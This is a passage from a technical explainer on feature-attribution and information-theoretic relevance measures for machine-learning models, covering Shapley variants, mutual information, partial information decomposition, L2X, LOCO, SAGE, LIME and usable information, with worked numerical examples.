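| do-Shapley, if savings cause income | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If a hidden common cause such as family wealth explains the correlation, the do-Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0, because changing someone's savings would not change their income.

A feature that the model ignores can receive do-Shapley credit, but only if changing it in the world would affect a feature that the model uses, not if the two are merely correlated.

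Like cc-Shapley, the method needs a causal graph, and people who disagree about the graph will get different scores. Even with the right graph, hidden common causes can make it impossible to work out the effect of a change from observational data. Witter and colleagues prove that checking d effects, one for each feature, is enough to tell whether all 2^d effects can be worked out in principle.

They also reduce the computation by skipping redundant changes. If education affects a decision only through income, then setting education makes no difference once income is set. Their algorithm finds the groups of changes with the same effect and evaluates each group once. The number of groups ranges from d to 2^d, depending on the graph. This saves nothing if every listed feature affects the output directly, as in a model that uses all its inputs.

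### Stating which value was computed

Many researchers now treat the choice between interventional and conditional values as dependent on the user's question. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues propose choosing whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". Sarpong and Commey suggest interventional values for debugging a model and finding out how it works, and conditional values for measuring predictive importance in the population. For tabular data, they suggest reporting interventional values by default and discussing conditional ones when features have a meaningful structural relation.

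This compromise hasn't ended the disagreement. Rozenfeld, writing four years after Chen and colleagues, still rejected conditional values for correlated features altogether. Sarpong and Commey wrote in 2026 that the debate "remains live". One reason they give is that realistic replacement values usually have to come from a second model, and researchers haven't agreed on how to check that model. They also know of no set of axioms that singles out Shapley values based on realistic inputs, as Shapley's axioms do for his formula. Covert and colleagues' uniqueness result applies to the value function, and it assumes that this function should obey the laws of probability.

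Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. The fourth item asks researchers to say whether the value function is interventional, conditional, based on a single reference input or something else. Other items cover the reference data, the number of samples and known problems. In their sample report on a credit-risk model, the researcher states that the values are interventional and based on 1,000 reference records, and that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. No professional body has adopted the checklist as a standard.

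A name alone may not identify the calculation. Sarpong and Commey describe Frye and colleagues' values as interventional quantities restricted to realistic inputs, but the formula Frye and colleagues give is the conditional expectation. The first SHAP paper also defined one quantity and computed another. Researchers can avoid this confusion by printing the formula and describing how they drew the replacement values.

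Readers also need to know what they can infer from the number. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state which conclusions it supports.

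One of their cards is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A plot of interventional SHAP values for age may rise from younger to older patients, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk for a patient if they were older. But in one of their examples, raising the patient's age lowered the prediction, because the effect of age depended on other features. The card therefore shows, next to the SHAP values, the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when age is varied for each of the 50 most similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor shouldn't use the plot to judge the effect of age.

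Günther and colleagues suggest that such cards could help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. The act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. This requirement applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

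## Measuring predictive relevance with information theory

Squared error works for numerical outputs, but many models return a category, such as a diagnosis or the name of an animal. Information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948, can measure predictive relevance for either kind of output because it uses only probabilities. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin.

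### Entropy and mutual information

Write f for the model's output on a randomly drawn input. The entropy of f is the uncertainty about it before anyone sees a feature:

H(f) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here y is a possible output, and p(y) is the share of inputs that produce it. The bank in the loan example approves half of all applications, so the entropy of its decision is 1 bit. If it approved 97%, the entropy would be only 0.19 bits, because guessing "approved" would almost always be right.

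The conditional entropy, H(f | X_S), is the uncertainty that remains on average when someone knows the features in S. The model approves 90% of applicants with high savings and 10% of those with low savings. In both groups the remaining entropy is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits

which is also the lowest average log loss that any prediction from savings can achieve. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the features reduces the entropy:

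I(f; X_S) = H(f) − H(f | X_S)

Savings therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the decision. Income carries the full 1 bit because it leaves no uncertainty. These figures apply to a perfect predictor. A less capable predictor may get less information from the same feature, and a related measure called usable information accounts for this.

Conditional mutual information is what feature i adds for someone who already knows the features in S:

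I(f; X_i | X_S) = H(f | X_S) − H(f | X_S, X_i)

| Feature | Bits alone | Bits added to the other feature |
|---|---|---|
| Income in the loan example | 1 | 0.469 |
| Savings in the loan example | 0.531 | 0 |
| Either switch of the staircase light | 0 | 1 |

By the chain rule, the information two features carry together about the output is the information one carries alone plus what the other adds once the first is known. Income carries 1 bit alone and savings then adds 0, for a total of 1 bit. The total is the same if savings comes first, since it carries 0.531 bits alone and income then adds 0.469.

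Mutual information is an average over all inputs. Pointwise mutual information scores a single case:

i(y; x_S) = log₂ [p(y | x_S) / p(y)]

For an approved applicant with high savings, the savings field provides log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. For an approved applicant with low savings, it provides log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits, because approval is unlikely given low savings. Savings predicts the decision correctly, as in the first case, in 90% of applications, so the average is again 0.531 bits.

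Mutual information is zero only if the features and the output are independent, whereas correlation can be zero even when they are dependent. Suppose a model flags patients whose temperature is unusually high or unusually low. The flag may be uncorrelated with temperature, in which case the covariance pattern that Haufe and colleagues use would be zero. But temperature completely determines the flag, so it carries all the information about the flag.

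### What a feature adds to all the others

For a model that always returns the same output for the same input, nothing remains uncertain once someone knows every feature. If the outputs are also discrete, what feature i adds to all the others is therefore the uncertainty that the others leave:

I(f; X_i | X_rest) = H(f | X_rest)

This is positive only if some real inputs differ in feature i and in output but match in all other features. A positive value therefore proves that the model is sensitive to the feature. In principle, an auditor could establish this from a record of past inputs and outputs, without running the model. A feature that the model ignores always gets zero, however well it predicts the output on its own.

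A value of zero proves much less. As with squared error, correlation between income and savings limits how much information income can add once savings is known. Income can add at most 0.469 bits if the two agree in 90% of applications, at most 0.081 bits if they agree in 99%, and nothing if they always agree. Exact duplicates therefore both get zero, even if the model uses one of them.

### Redundancy and synergy

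Information is redundant if each of two features supplies it separately. For example, a clerk learns much the same thing about the bank's decision from income as from savings. Information is synergistic if only the pair supplies it, as when someone has to see both switches to learn anything about the light. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare synergy to a pair of letters, one containing an encrypted message and the other explaining how to decrypt it.

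Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the information in a set of features into such parts. For two features there are four: the redundancy, the information unique to each feature, and the synergy. They have to satisfy three equations:

I(f; X1) = redundancy + unique1

I(f; X2) = redundancy + unique2

I(f; X1, X2) = redundancy + unique1 + unique2 + synergy

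Subtracting the second equation from the third gives

I(f; X1 | X2) = unique1 + synergy

so conditional mutual information mixes two of the parts. The 0.469 bits that income adds to savings are unique to income, while the 1 bit that one switch adds to the other is pure synergy.

If no part can be negative, the equations have only one solution in both examples. Savings adds no information beyond what income provides, so its unique information and the synergy must both be zero. That leaves a redundancy of 0.531.

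Usually, however, three equations can't determine four unknowns. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with both high income and high savings, and the two features are independent, each high for half the applicants. The entropy of the decision is then 0.811 bits. Each feature provides 0.311 bits about the decision alone and 0.5 bits once the other is known. The redundancy could be 0, with 0.311 bits unique to each feature and a synergy of 0.189. It could also be 0.311, with no unique information and a synergy of 0.5, or anything in between. The gap between unknowns and equations widens with more features. For three features, *Multivariate information measures* (2011) counts 18 parts, but there are only seven equations.

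Someone therefore has to define one of the parts, and Williams and Beer defined redundancy. For each possible output, they found the smallest amount of information that any one feature provides about it, then averaged these amounts. In the example, this gives a redundancy of 0.311.

Harder and colleagues criticised this definition in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012). Their main counterexample has two independent bits and a target that records both. Each bit determines half of the target and gives no information about the other half, but Williams and Beer's measure finds 1 bit of redundancy. The measure compares only how much information the features give about each output, not whether that information is the same. Liardi and colleagues mention another objection, that the measured redundancy can fall when the target becomes more detailed.

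Researchers have since proposed at least 19 approaches, and Liardi and colleagues found no consensus on the best one. A theorem in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why. It proves that no decomposition can have all three of these properties:

- No part is ever negative.
- The redundancy about a pair of targets equals the redundancy about one of them plus the redundancy about the other once the first is known.
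- Relabelling the values of a feature or the target changes nothing.

Each of these properties looks reasonable because ordinary mutual information has a corresponding one. Some researchers give up the first property and interpret negative parts as misinformation, much like the −2.32 bits from an approved applicant's low savings.

A definition that depended only on how often each combination of features and output occurs would not show which of two duplicate features a model uses, even if everyone agreed on that definition.

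### Existing scores as amounts of information

Covert and colleagues identified the information quantity that each of several familiar value functions measures. They treat the model's output as a set of probabilities, one for each class. Let Y be the true outcome and Z a simulated outcome drawn from the model's probabilities. If the model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying, Z is "repays" with probability 0.7.

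Some rows of their table use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution q is from another distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

KL divergence is the average extra log loss from predicting with q when the right probabilities are p. The quantities below leave out constants that don't depend on which features are present.

| Value function | What it measures | A method that uses it |
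|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of a class, for one input | The true probability of that class given x_S | SHAP |
| Minus the log loss on the true outcome, for one input | Pointwise mutual information between the outcome and x_S | LossSHAP |
| Minus the expected log loss on the outcome, for one input | Minus the divergence of Y's distribution given x_S from its distribution given x | INVASE |
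| Minus the average log loss on the true outcome | I(Y; X_S) | Permutation importance |
| Minus the log loss on the model's output, for one input | Minus the divergence of Z's distribution given x_S from its distribution given x | L2X |
| Minus the average log loss on the model's output | I(Z; X_S) | Shapley Effects |

All six rows require that the method remove features by taking the conditional expectation. In the loan example, the conditional expectation given savings is a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of approval, which reduces the average log loss from 1 bit to 0.469. This reduction of 0.531 bits is the mutual information. The marginal expectation is 0.5 whatever the savings, so the loss stays at 1 bit and savings gets a score of zero. Permutation importance in its usual form is a marginal method, so it measures mutual information only if an analyst modifies it or if the features are independent.

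The first four rows also require an optimal model, one whose probabilities are exactly right. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that such models are rare in practice. The last two rows hold even for a bad model, because they compare predictions with the model's own output.

Applying the Shapley formula to the last row divides the information among the features. In the loan example, income gets ½(1 + 0.469) = 0.73 bits and savings gets ½(0.531 + 0) = 0.27 bits. Income's share of the total is 73%, compared with 68% under squared error, so the choice of penalty makes a modest difference here.

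### Choosing which features to show

L2X, short for "learning to explain", uses mutual information to select features for each prediction. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, describe an explainer E that looks at the whole input x and returns a set S of k features to show. It should choose them so that the features shown carry as much information as possible about the output:

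maximise I(X_S; Z) over all explainers E, where S is the set that E chooses for X

Their Theorem 1 reduces this to a separate choice for each input. The best explainer picks

E*(x) = the set S of k features that minimises E[log₂ 1/p(Z | x_S) | x]

The goal is to minimise the average surprise, in bits, of someone who sees only the features in S and then learns the output. The proof works one input at a time. No explainer can produce less surprise on an input than the set of features that minimises it, so no explainer can do better on average than one that always picks that set. The calculation leaves out anything an observer could infer from the choice of features itself, which later caused problems for the method.

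Suppose a bank approves anyone with high income or high savings, and L2X can select only one feature for each applicant. It would select income for an applicant with high income and low savings, because high income guarantees approval, and savings for an applicant with low income and high savings. A single ranking for the whole dataset couldn't make this distinction.

In practice nobody knows p(Z | x_S), and there is a different distribution for every set of k features. L2X replaces it with an approximation q, using the fact that

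E[log₂ p(Z | X_S)] ≥ E[log₂ q(Z | X_S)]

with equality only if q equals p. A poor approximation therefore underestimates the information and never overestimates it. If q gave applicants with high savings an 80% chance of approval instead of 90%, and those with low savings 20% instead of 10%, the estimate for savings would be 0.478 bits instead of 0.531. Raising this lower bound improves the approximation and the choice of features together.

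L2X trains two neural networks to do this. One scores the features and selects k of them, and the other predicts the output from the selected features, with the rest set to zero. Selecting a feature is all or nothing, so a small change in its score usually doesn't change the selection and gives no useful gradient for training. L2X therefore uses a smooth random approximation to the selection during training. After training, L2X explains an input with a single pass through the selecting network, whereas LIME and SHAP run the model many times per input.

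Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X on four synthetic datasets whose relevant features they knew. They trained a neural network on each dataset and used six methods to rank the features for 10,000 inputs. A method did well if the relevant features came near the top.

| Dataset | What determines the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | The product of two features | L2X, SHAP and DeepLIFT did best |
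| Orange skin | The sum of the squares of four features | All methods were close to optimal, and L2X and LIME were the most consistent |
| Nonlinear additive | A sum of four terms, each a different function of one feature | L2X did best |
| Switch | One feature decides which of two groups of four features matters | L2X did best |

DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, compares an input with a reference input. The XOR result is useful because a method that considered one feature at a time would miss both features. But the features in the first three datasets are independent of one another, so those tests contain no proxies and can't show how L2X treats a feature that merely predicts the output. The researchers also set the number of features L2X selects.

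L2X then picked ten words from each of a set of film reviews. Given only those words, a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative returned the same answer as for the full review 90.8% of the time. People who read the ten words agreed with the model on 84.4% of reviews.

### A ratio for correlated features

Conditional mutual information has no fixed upper limit, and it becomes hard to estimate when there are many other features to condition on. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, address both problems. For each feature i, their method selects a small group N of features that are strongly related to it and computes

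MCIR_i = 2U / (U + J)

where U = I(f; X_i | X_N) is what the feature adds to its neighbours, and J = I(f; X_i, X_N) is what they all carry together. The score lies between 0 and 1. In the loan example, with each feature as the other's neighbour, income scores 2 × 0.469 / (0.469 + 1) = 0.64 and savings scores 0. Both switches of the staircase light score 1.

Exact duplicates still score zero if each is the other's neighbour. Sengupta and colleagues accept that statistical dependence alone can't show which duplicate is the original. The ratio also doesn't show how much information a feature carries. A feature that carries 0.01 bits scores 1 if its neighbours carry none, so it would rank above income.

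In a simulation of household electricity use, researchers added noisy copies of one feature and measured how much the ranking of the four original features changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 2 (complete reversal). With 40 copies, the MCIR ranking changed by 0.53 and the ordinary mutual information ranking changed by 1.33. With five copies, however, the mutual information ranking did not change, while the MCIR ranking changed by 0.47.

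Results on real data were mixed. In one test, the researchers ranked 2,048 internal features of an image classifier and deleted the top 128. Accuracy fell from 96% to 84% when they used MCIR's ranking and to 90% when they ranked by mutual information. MCIR did best of the four methods they compared.

The opposite happened with forecasts of household electricity demand in five regions of Norway. The researchers replaced features with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how quickly the forecasts got worse. Of the four rankings tested, MCIR's worsened the forecasts least in every region. One possible reason is that this test measures how sensitive the model is to its features. A model may rely heavily on recent demand, but if several features record nearly the same thing, each adds little information beyond the others and gets a low MCIR score. On movement data from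 smartphones, no method gave the most stable rankings in every comparison.

The scores also depend on how the analyst estimates mutual information. On the simulated electricity data, two standard estimators produced top-ten lists with an average overlap of 0.40, where 1 means identical lists.

### Continuous outputs

Sengupta and colleagues assume that each group of features carries a finite amount of information about the output. A model with continuous outputs can break this assumption. Suppose the bank returns f = x1, where the income x1 is now continuous. Learning the income reveals the output to an unlimited number of binary digits, and each further digit can add as much as one bit, so the mutual information is infinite.

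Comparisons between features then fail, because neither a ratio nor a Shapley value can divide up an infinite total. If income and savings follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, savings carries −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) = 0.74 bits of information about the output. Income adds infinitely many bits, even when savings is already known.

An analyst can avoid this by sorting the outputs into bins. With ten equally common bins, income carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and with a thousand it carries about 10, so scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same bins. A model made of decision trees has a finite number of possible outputs, so the information is finite even without binning, but the amount may still depend on how finely the trees divide the inputs.

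If the outputs are probabilities, the analyst can instead measure how much information features carry about the simulated outcome Z, as in the last row of Covert and colleagues' table. The diabetes model from the breakfast example returns a continuous probability that averages 0.15, so the entropy of Z is 0.61 bits. No set of features can carry more information about Z than that.

Unlike information about the output, information about Z depends on how far apart the model's outputs are. Suppose a model returns 0.51 for high incomes and 0.49 for low ones, each half of the time. Income carries 1 bit about the output because it determines which number the model returns, but only 0.0003 bits about Z because the two numbers are almost equal. An auditor checking whether a model uses income at all would need the information about the output, which detects any dependence, however slight.

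### Information about interventions

Mutual information measures predictive relevance when its probabilities describe inputs as they occur. The same formula can measure the effects of changes if the probabilities describe interventions. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define the information flow from X to Y as

I(X → Y) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / Σ_x′ p(x′) p(y | do(x′))]

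*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out that replacing each do(x) with x gives ordinary mutual information. Ay and Polani also define a version with some background variables held fixed. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes it as the mutual information between X and Y when someone sets the background variables and randomises X.

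In the loan example, the approval rate is 50% whatever value someone writes into the savings field, so the flow from savings to the decision is 0. The flow from income is 1 bit, even if someone holds savings fixed. In the bank's records, however, income adds only 0.469 bits of information about the decision once savings is known.

In one of Ay and Polani's examples, X and Y are exact copies of the same random bit, and the output Z copies X. The conditional mutual information between X and Z given Y is 0, but the information flow from X to Z with Y held fixed is 1 bit. Ay and Polani then change the rule so that Z copies X only when X and Y agree, and is random otherwise. X and Y always agree in the data, so nobody could detect the change by observation, but the flow falls to 0.31 bits.

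Holding a variable fixed can also increase the flow. In another example, the output is the XOR of two bits that both copy the same source. The two bits are always equal, so the output is always 0 and no variable carries information about it. But holding one bit fixed and randomising the source makes the output vary with the source, so the flow from the source to the output is 1 bit.

*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies another information-theoretic measure of interventions, causal information gain, which is based on how much setting a variable reduces the output's entropy. Gain and flow can disagree. In the XOR example, setting one of the two equal bits and leaving the other random raises the output's entropy from 0 to 1 bit, so the gain is −1 bit. The flow from that bit is 0, because the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value the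 bit is set to.

*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) uses information flow to explain classifiers. The paper proves that information flow equals ordinary mutual information in the causal graph it uses, so the measure is the same whether variables are observed or set.

When the two differ, information flow has the same problem as other measures of sensitivity. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) objects that an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the undisturbed system. In the bank's model, for example, the flow from income with savings held fixed gives equal weight to common and rare combinations of income and savings.

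## Measuring predictive relevance with predictive models

An analyst can also measure the predictive relevance of savings by training two models to predict the bank's decisions, one with the savings field and one without it, and comparing their errors on applications not used to train either model. The comparison measures how much the field helps these models, whereas mutual information measures how much it would help a perfect predictor.

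Most of these methods come from statistics, where the target is a real outcome Y, such as repayment. They measure relevance to the model's output instead if the analyst fits the new predictors to f(X).

### Leaving a feature out, or using it alone

LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out" (a covariate is a feature), comes from *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). The analyst trains a model on all the features, trains another without feature i, and records how much the error rises:

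LOCO_i = error(all except i) − error(all)

The opposite approach trains a model on feature i alone and compares it with a guess that uses no features. Both methods normally predict the real outcome. With the bank's decision as the target and squared error as the penalty, they give these scores:

| | Gain from the feature alone | Loss from leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Savings | 0.16 | 0 |

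Savings alone explains 64% of the output's variance, but leaving it out of the predictive model doesn't lower R². Leaving out income lowers R² by only 0.09, because savings makes up for most of the lost predictive power.

LOCO retrains the model, while permutation importance keeps the existing one. If a bank's model ignores debts, shuffling the debts column doesn't change the model's error, even if debts cause many defaults. LOCO may still give debts a high score, because it trains new models to predict repayment and these can use the debts. That score measures how much debts could help predict repayment, not how the bank's current model works.

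LOCO can miss information that several features share. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out that LOCO tests only d of the 2^d possible subsets and can overlook the value of a group. Exact duplicates both score zero. Du and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which one feature is the square of another. Suppose an outcome depends on how far a patient's temperature is from normal, in either direction, and the data contain both the deviation and its square. Removing the square loses nothing if the model can square the deviation itself, and removing the deviation loses nothing because its sign doesn't matter. Both features therefore score zero, although together they determine the outcome.

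### SAGE

SAGE avoids relying on a single comparison by averaging over all the orders in which features can arrive. Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). It applies the Shapley formula to the value function

v(S) = −E[ℓ(F(X_S), Y)]

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction and F(x_S) is the existing model's prediction when it has only the features in S. The target is the real outcome. As *iSAGE* (2023) explains, the scores add up to the model's improvement over a prediction made without any features.

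Unlike LOCO, SAGE doesn't retrain the model, so it needs a rule for removing features, and its definition uses the conditional expectation. If the target is the bank's decision instead of repayment, income gets 0.17 and savings gets 0.08, the same division of the variance as in earlier sections. But *iSAGE* assumes that features are independent, which amounts to using the marginal expectation. The prediction from savings alone is then 0.5 for every applicant, so income gets the full 0.25 and savings gets 0.

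*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the objection that features the model doesn't use can get credit. It adds the practical objection that most features get a score above zero, which makes the list of important features too long to be useful.

### LIME and its replacement values

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the original model's output on altered versions of the input. Its target is always the output. Covert and colleagues write the fitting problem as a search for the coefficients b that minimise

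Σ_S π(S) × (b_0 + Σ_{i in S} b_i − v(S))² + penalty

Here v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and LIME replaces the others. The weights π(S) determine how much each altered input counts, and the penalty can shrink small coefficients to zero.

The replacement values determine what the coefficients mean. For data in tables, LIME replaces each removed feature separately, with a value that differs from the original. It sorts continuous features into ranges and picks a different range. For the applicant with high income and high savings, replaced fields are always low, so the model approves the application if LIME keeps the income and rejects it otherwise. Without a penalty, the best formula gives income a coefficient of 1 and savings a coefficient of 0, and these coefficients measure sensitivity.

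Now suppose the analyst draws the replacements from real applications that share the kept values. The third column shows the average outputs:

| Fields kept | LIME's usual replacements | Replacements from matching applications |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Savings | 0 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit to the third column gives income a coefficient of 0.3 and savings 0.2, which are the conditional Shapley values. The bank's model and the type of surrogate are the same in both cases, but the coefficients now measure how much each feature helps predict the model's output.

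The scores also depend on how the fit weights the inputs. Covert and colleagues show that the same fit produces leave-one-out scores if it considers only inputs with at most one feature missing, and single-feature scores if it considers only inputs with at most one feature present. A particular set of weights between these two extremes produces Shapley values.

An analyst can also fit a surrogate directly to real records, but its coefficients may then misrepresent the model. For example, the model that flags patients with an unusually high or low temperature might be run on records where nurses ticked an "unwell" box for exactly those patients. The model never reads the box, but a linear surrogate can predict the flag perfectly from it. The surrogate can't do so from temperature, because no straight line is high at both ends and low in the middle, so it gives all the weight to the box.

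### From log loss to mutual information

If the penalty is log loss, the gain from the best possible predictor is the same quantity as mutual information. Let g be a rule that takes the known features x_S and returns a probability g(y | x_S) for each possible output y. When the output turns out to be y, its log loss is log₂ 1/g(y | x_S). Write p(y | x_S) for the true probabilities. Over all inputs with the values x_S, the average log loss is

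Σ_y p(y | x_S) log₂ [1 / g(y | x_S)] = H(f | X_S = x_S) + D(p ‖ g)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the output among these inputs, and it doesn't depend on g. The second is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if g equals p. The best rule therefore returns the true probabilities. Averaging over all values of x_S gives

lowest log loss with the features in S = H(f | X_S)

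lowest log loss without any features = H(f)

and the difference between them is I(f; X_S). It follows that the best single-feature predictor gains the feature's mutual information with the output, while a feature's LOCO score is its conditional mutual information given the others.

So with log loss, unlimited predictors and unlimited data, measuring information is the same as measuring prediction. Under squared error, the two measures can rank features differently even with perfect predictors. Suppose an insurer's model predicts a customer's yearly medical costs, in thousands of dollars, as f = x1 + 100x2. Half of the customers wear glasses (x1 = 1), and 1% need dialysis (x2 = 1), independently of whether they wear glasses.

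| Feature | Bits about the output | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1 | 0.25 |
| Dialysis | 0.08 | 99 |

Information theory ranks glasses first, because they remove more uncertainty than dialysis does about which of the four possible numbers the model will return. An insurer planning its budget would care about squared error, which ranks dialysis first because a guess that ignores dialysis is sometimes wrong by almost $100,000.

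Squared error can also miss a feature entirely. Du and colleagues prove that a LOCO score based on squared error is zero whenever the feature doesn't change the average outcome once the other features are known. A feature that makes the outcome more variable without changing its average therefore scores zero, though log loss would detect it.

### Usable information

A feature may carry information that a real predictor can't extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted enemy messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them, but they may be useless to anyone else.

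To measure what a particular observer can extract, Xu and colleagues choose a predictive family V, the set of rules that the observer is able to use. It might contain all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain size. The definitions copy Shannon's, except that the best rule must come from V:

H_V(Y) = lowest average log loss that a rule in V achieves without seeing X

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average log loss that a rule in V achieves when it sees X

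I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information. Y may be the real outcome or the model's output. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer be free to ignore X. For every prediction that some rule in V can make, V must contain a rule that always makes that prediction. Usable information is therefore never negative, and it is zero whenever X and Y are independent.

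If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only rules that predict a bell curve with variance ½, the observer can choose only the curve's centre, c. The log loss in natural units is then (y − c)² plus a constant, so usable information is the reduction in squared error. Xu and colleagues prove this for centres that are linear functions of the features, where usable information equals the variance that a linear regression explains. The insurer's two rankings differ because information theory assumes an observer who can assign any probability to each of the four costs, while squared error assumes one who can choose only the centre of a bell curve.

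The staircase light shows how much the choice of family can matter. The output is x1 XOR x2, and each switch is up half the time. A logistic regression predicts the probability that the light is on as

σ(a + b1x1 + b2x2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Its weighted sum can't be high when exactly one switch is up and low when neither or both are. The best it can do is set all three coefficients to zero and predict ½ every time. Its log loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the switches, so the switches give it 0 bits of usable information out of a possible 1.

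Adding a column x3 that contains x1 XOR x2 raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit. With a coefficient of 20 on x3 and a constant of −10, the regression's log loss is about 0.00007 bits, and scaling both up brings it arbitrarily close to zero. Mutual information stays at 1 bit, because x3 gives an unlimited observer no information beyond the two switches.

By the data processing inequality, no calculation on X can increase its mutual information with Y. A calculation can increase usable information, however, because decoding a message or computing an XOR makes existing information easier to use. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about text, where some ways of representing the words are easier to learn from than others. Unlike mutual information, which is symmetric, usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. For example, modern encryption relies on functions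 that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, so an observer can predict the result from the input but not the input from the result.

LOCO scores also depend on the model family. Leaving out x3 increases a logistic regression's loss by 1 bit but doesn't change an unlimited predictor's loss, because an unlimited predictor can compute x3 from the switches. If the two switches actually control the light, x3 is a proxy, and editing it in the data doesn't change the light. The regression still gets all its information about the light from x3 rather than from the switches.

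### Usable information in single cases

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single cases. The analyst trains a model g′ on the inputs and another model g on empty inputs, so that g learns only how common each answer is. For an input x with the correct answer y, the pointwise V-information is

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

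Here g′[x](y) is the probability that g′ assigns to y given x, and g[∅](y) is the probability that g assigns to y without any input. The average PVI over new cases estimates the usable information. A single PVI can be negative, which means that g′ gave y a lower probability with the input than g did without it.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used this method to study what makes datasets easy or hard for language models, so their targets were human labels, not a model's output. On three datasets, the average PVI was 2.5 to 3.0 bits higher for cases that BERT, an early language model, classified correctly than for cases it got wrong. Some of the cases with the lowest values were mislabeled.

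They also altered the inputs to compare how much different attributes contribute. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information BERT could use. A model could therefore do well on that dataset by looking for those words and still miss subtler abuse. In another dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, word order made little difference.

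Measuring usable information in bits can also reveal changes that accuracy does not. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on the sentence task for ten rounds. By the last round, usable information on new cases had fallen to its lowest level, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak. The models had started to assign less probability to the right answers long before they began to choose wrong ones.

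### Relevance to a limited observer

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative" version of Shannon's measure. Whether it is good for the measure to vary with the observer depends on who needs the explanation.

For a clerk who has to guess the bank's decisions, the score should measure how much information the clerk can extract from each feature. An account number identifies one applicant and so determines the model's decision about that person. Its mutual information with the decision is the full 1 bit. But only someone with a list of past decisions could use the number, and the list would not help with a new applicant. A family of simple rules would get almost nothing from the account number and 0.531 bits from savings, which is a more useful ranking for the clerk. The same applies to a person or a language model that has to predict another model's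 behaviour.

An auditor has more reason to worry, because a bank that wanted a clean report could choose a weaker predictive model. Suppose the decisions of the bank's own model reveal applicants' race, but only through a complicated combination of outputs. A logistic regression may find 0 usable bits of information about race where a neural network would find many.

If V can represent how common each output is, usable information is never greater than mutual information, because H_V(Y) equals H(Y) and H_V(Y | X) can't be lower than H(Y | X). Once the analyst has ruled out estimation error, a positive value therefore proves that X carries information about Y, but a value of zero shows only that no predictor in V could extract any. An auditor should try the strongest predictors available and report which ones they used.

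Choosing a family of models also makes the measure easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as the dataset grows, and that the bound on this error is tighter for simpler families. But simpler families are also more likely to miss a predictive relationship.

### Sharing credit among correlated features

Even with a perfect predictor, someone has to decide how much credit the scores should give redundant features. Du and colleagues argue that this depends on the purpose. LOCO suits someone choosing which measurements to pay for, because a measurement that repeats another should get no credit. If the goal is instead to learn which measurements carry the signal, both may deserve credit.

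Their method for this second purpose, disentangled feature importance or DFI, has three steps:

1. Convert the features into the same number of new variables that are independent of one another, changing the data as little as possible.
2. For each new variable, compute how much of the prediction's variance remains when all the other new variables are known.
3. Pass these amounts back to the original features according to how strongly each feature varies with each new variable.

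A continuous version of the loan example shows the arithmetic. Let income and savings follow bell curves with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let f = x1. The conversion that changes the data least gives two new variables, z1 and z2, with

x1 = 0.894z1 + 0.447z2

x2 = 0.447z1 + 0.894z2

The output is x1, so z1 accounts for 0.894² = 0.8 of the variance and z2 for 0.447² = 0.2. Passing these amounts back with the squared coefficients gives

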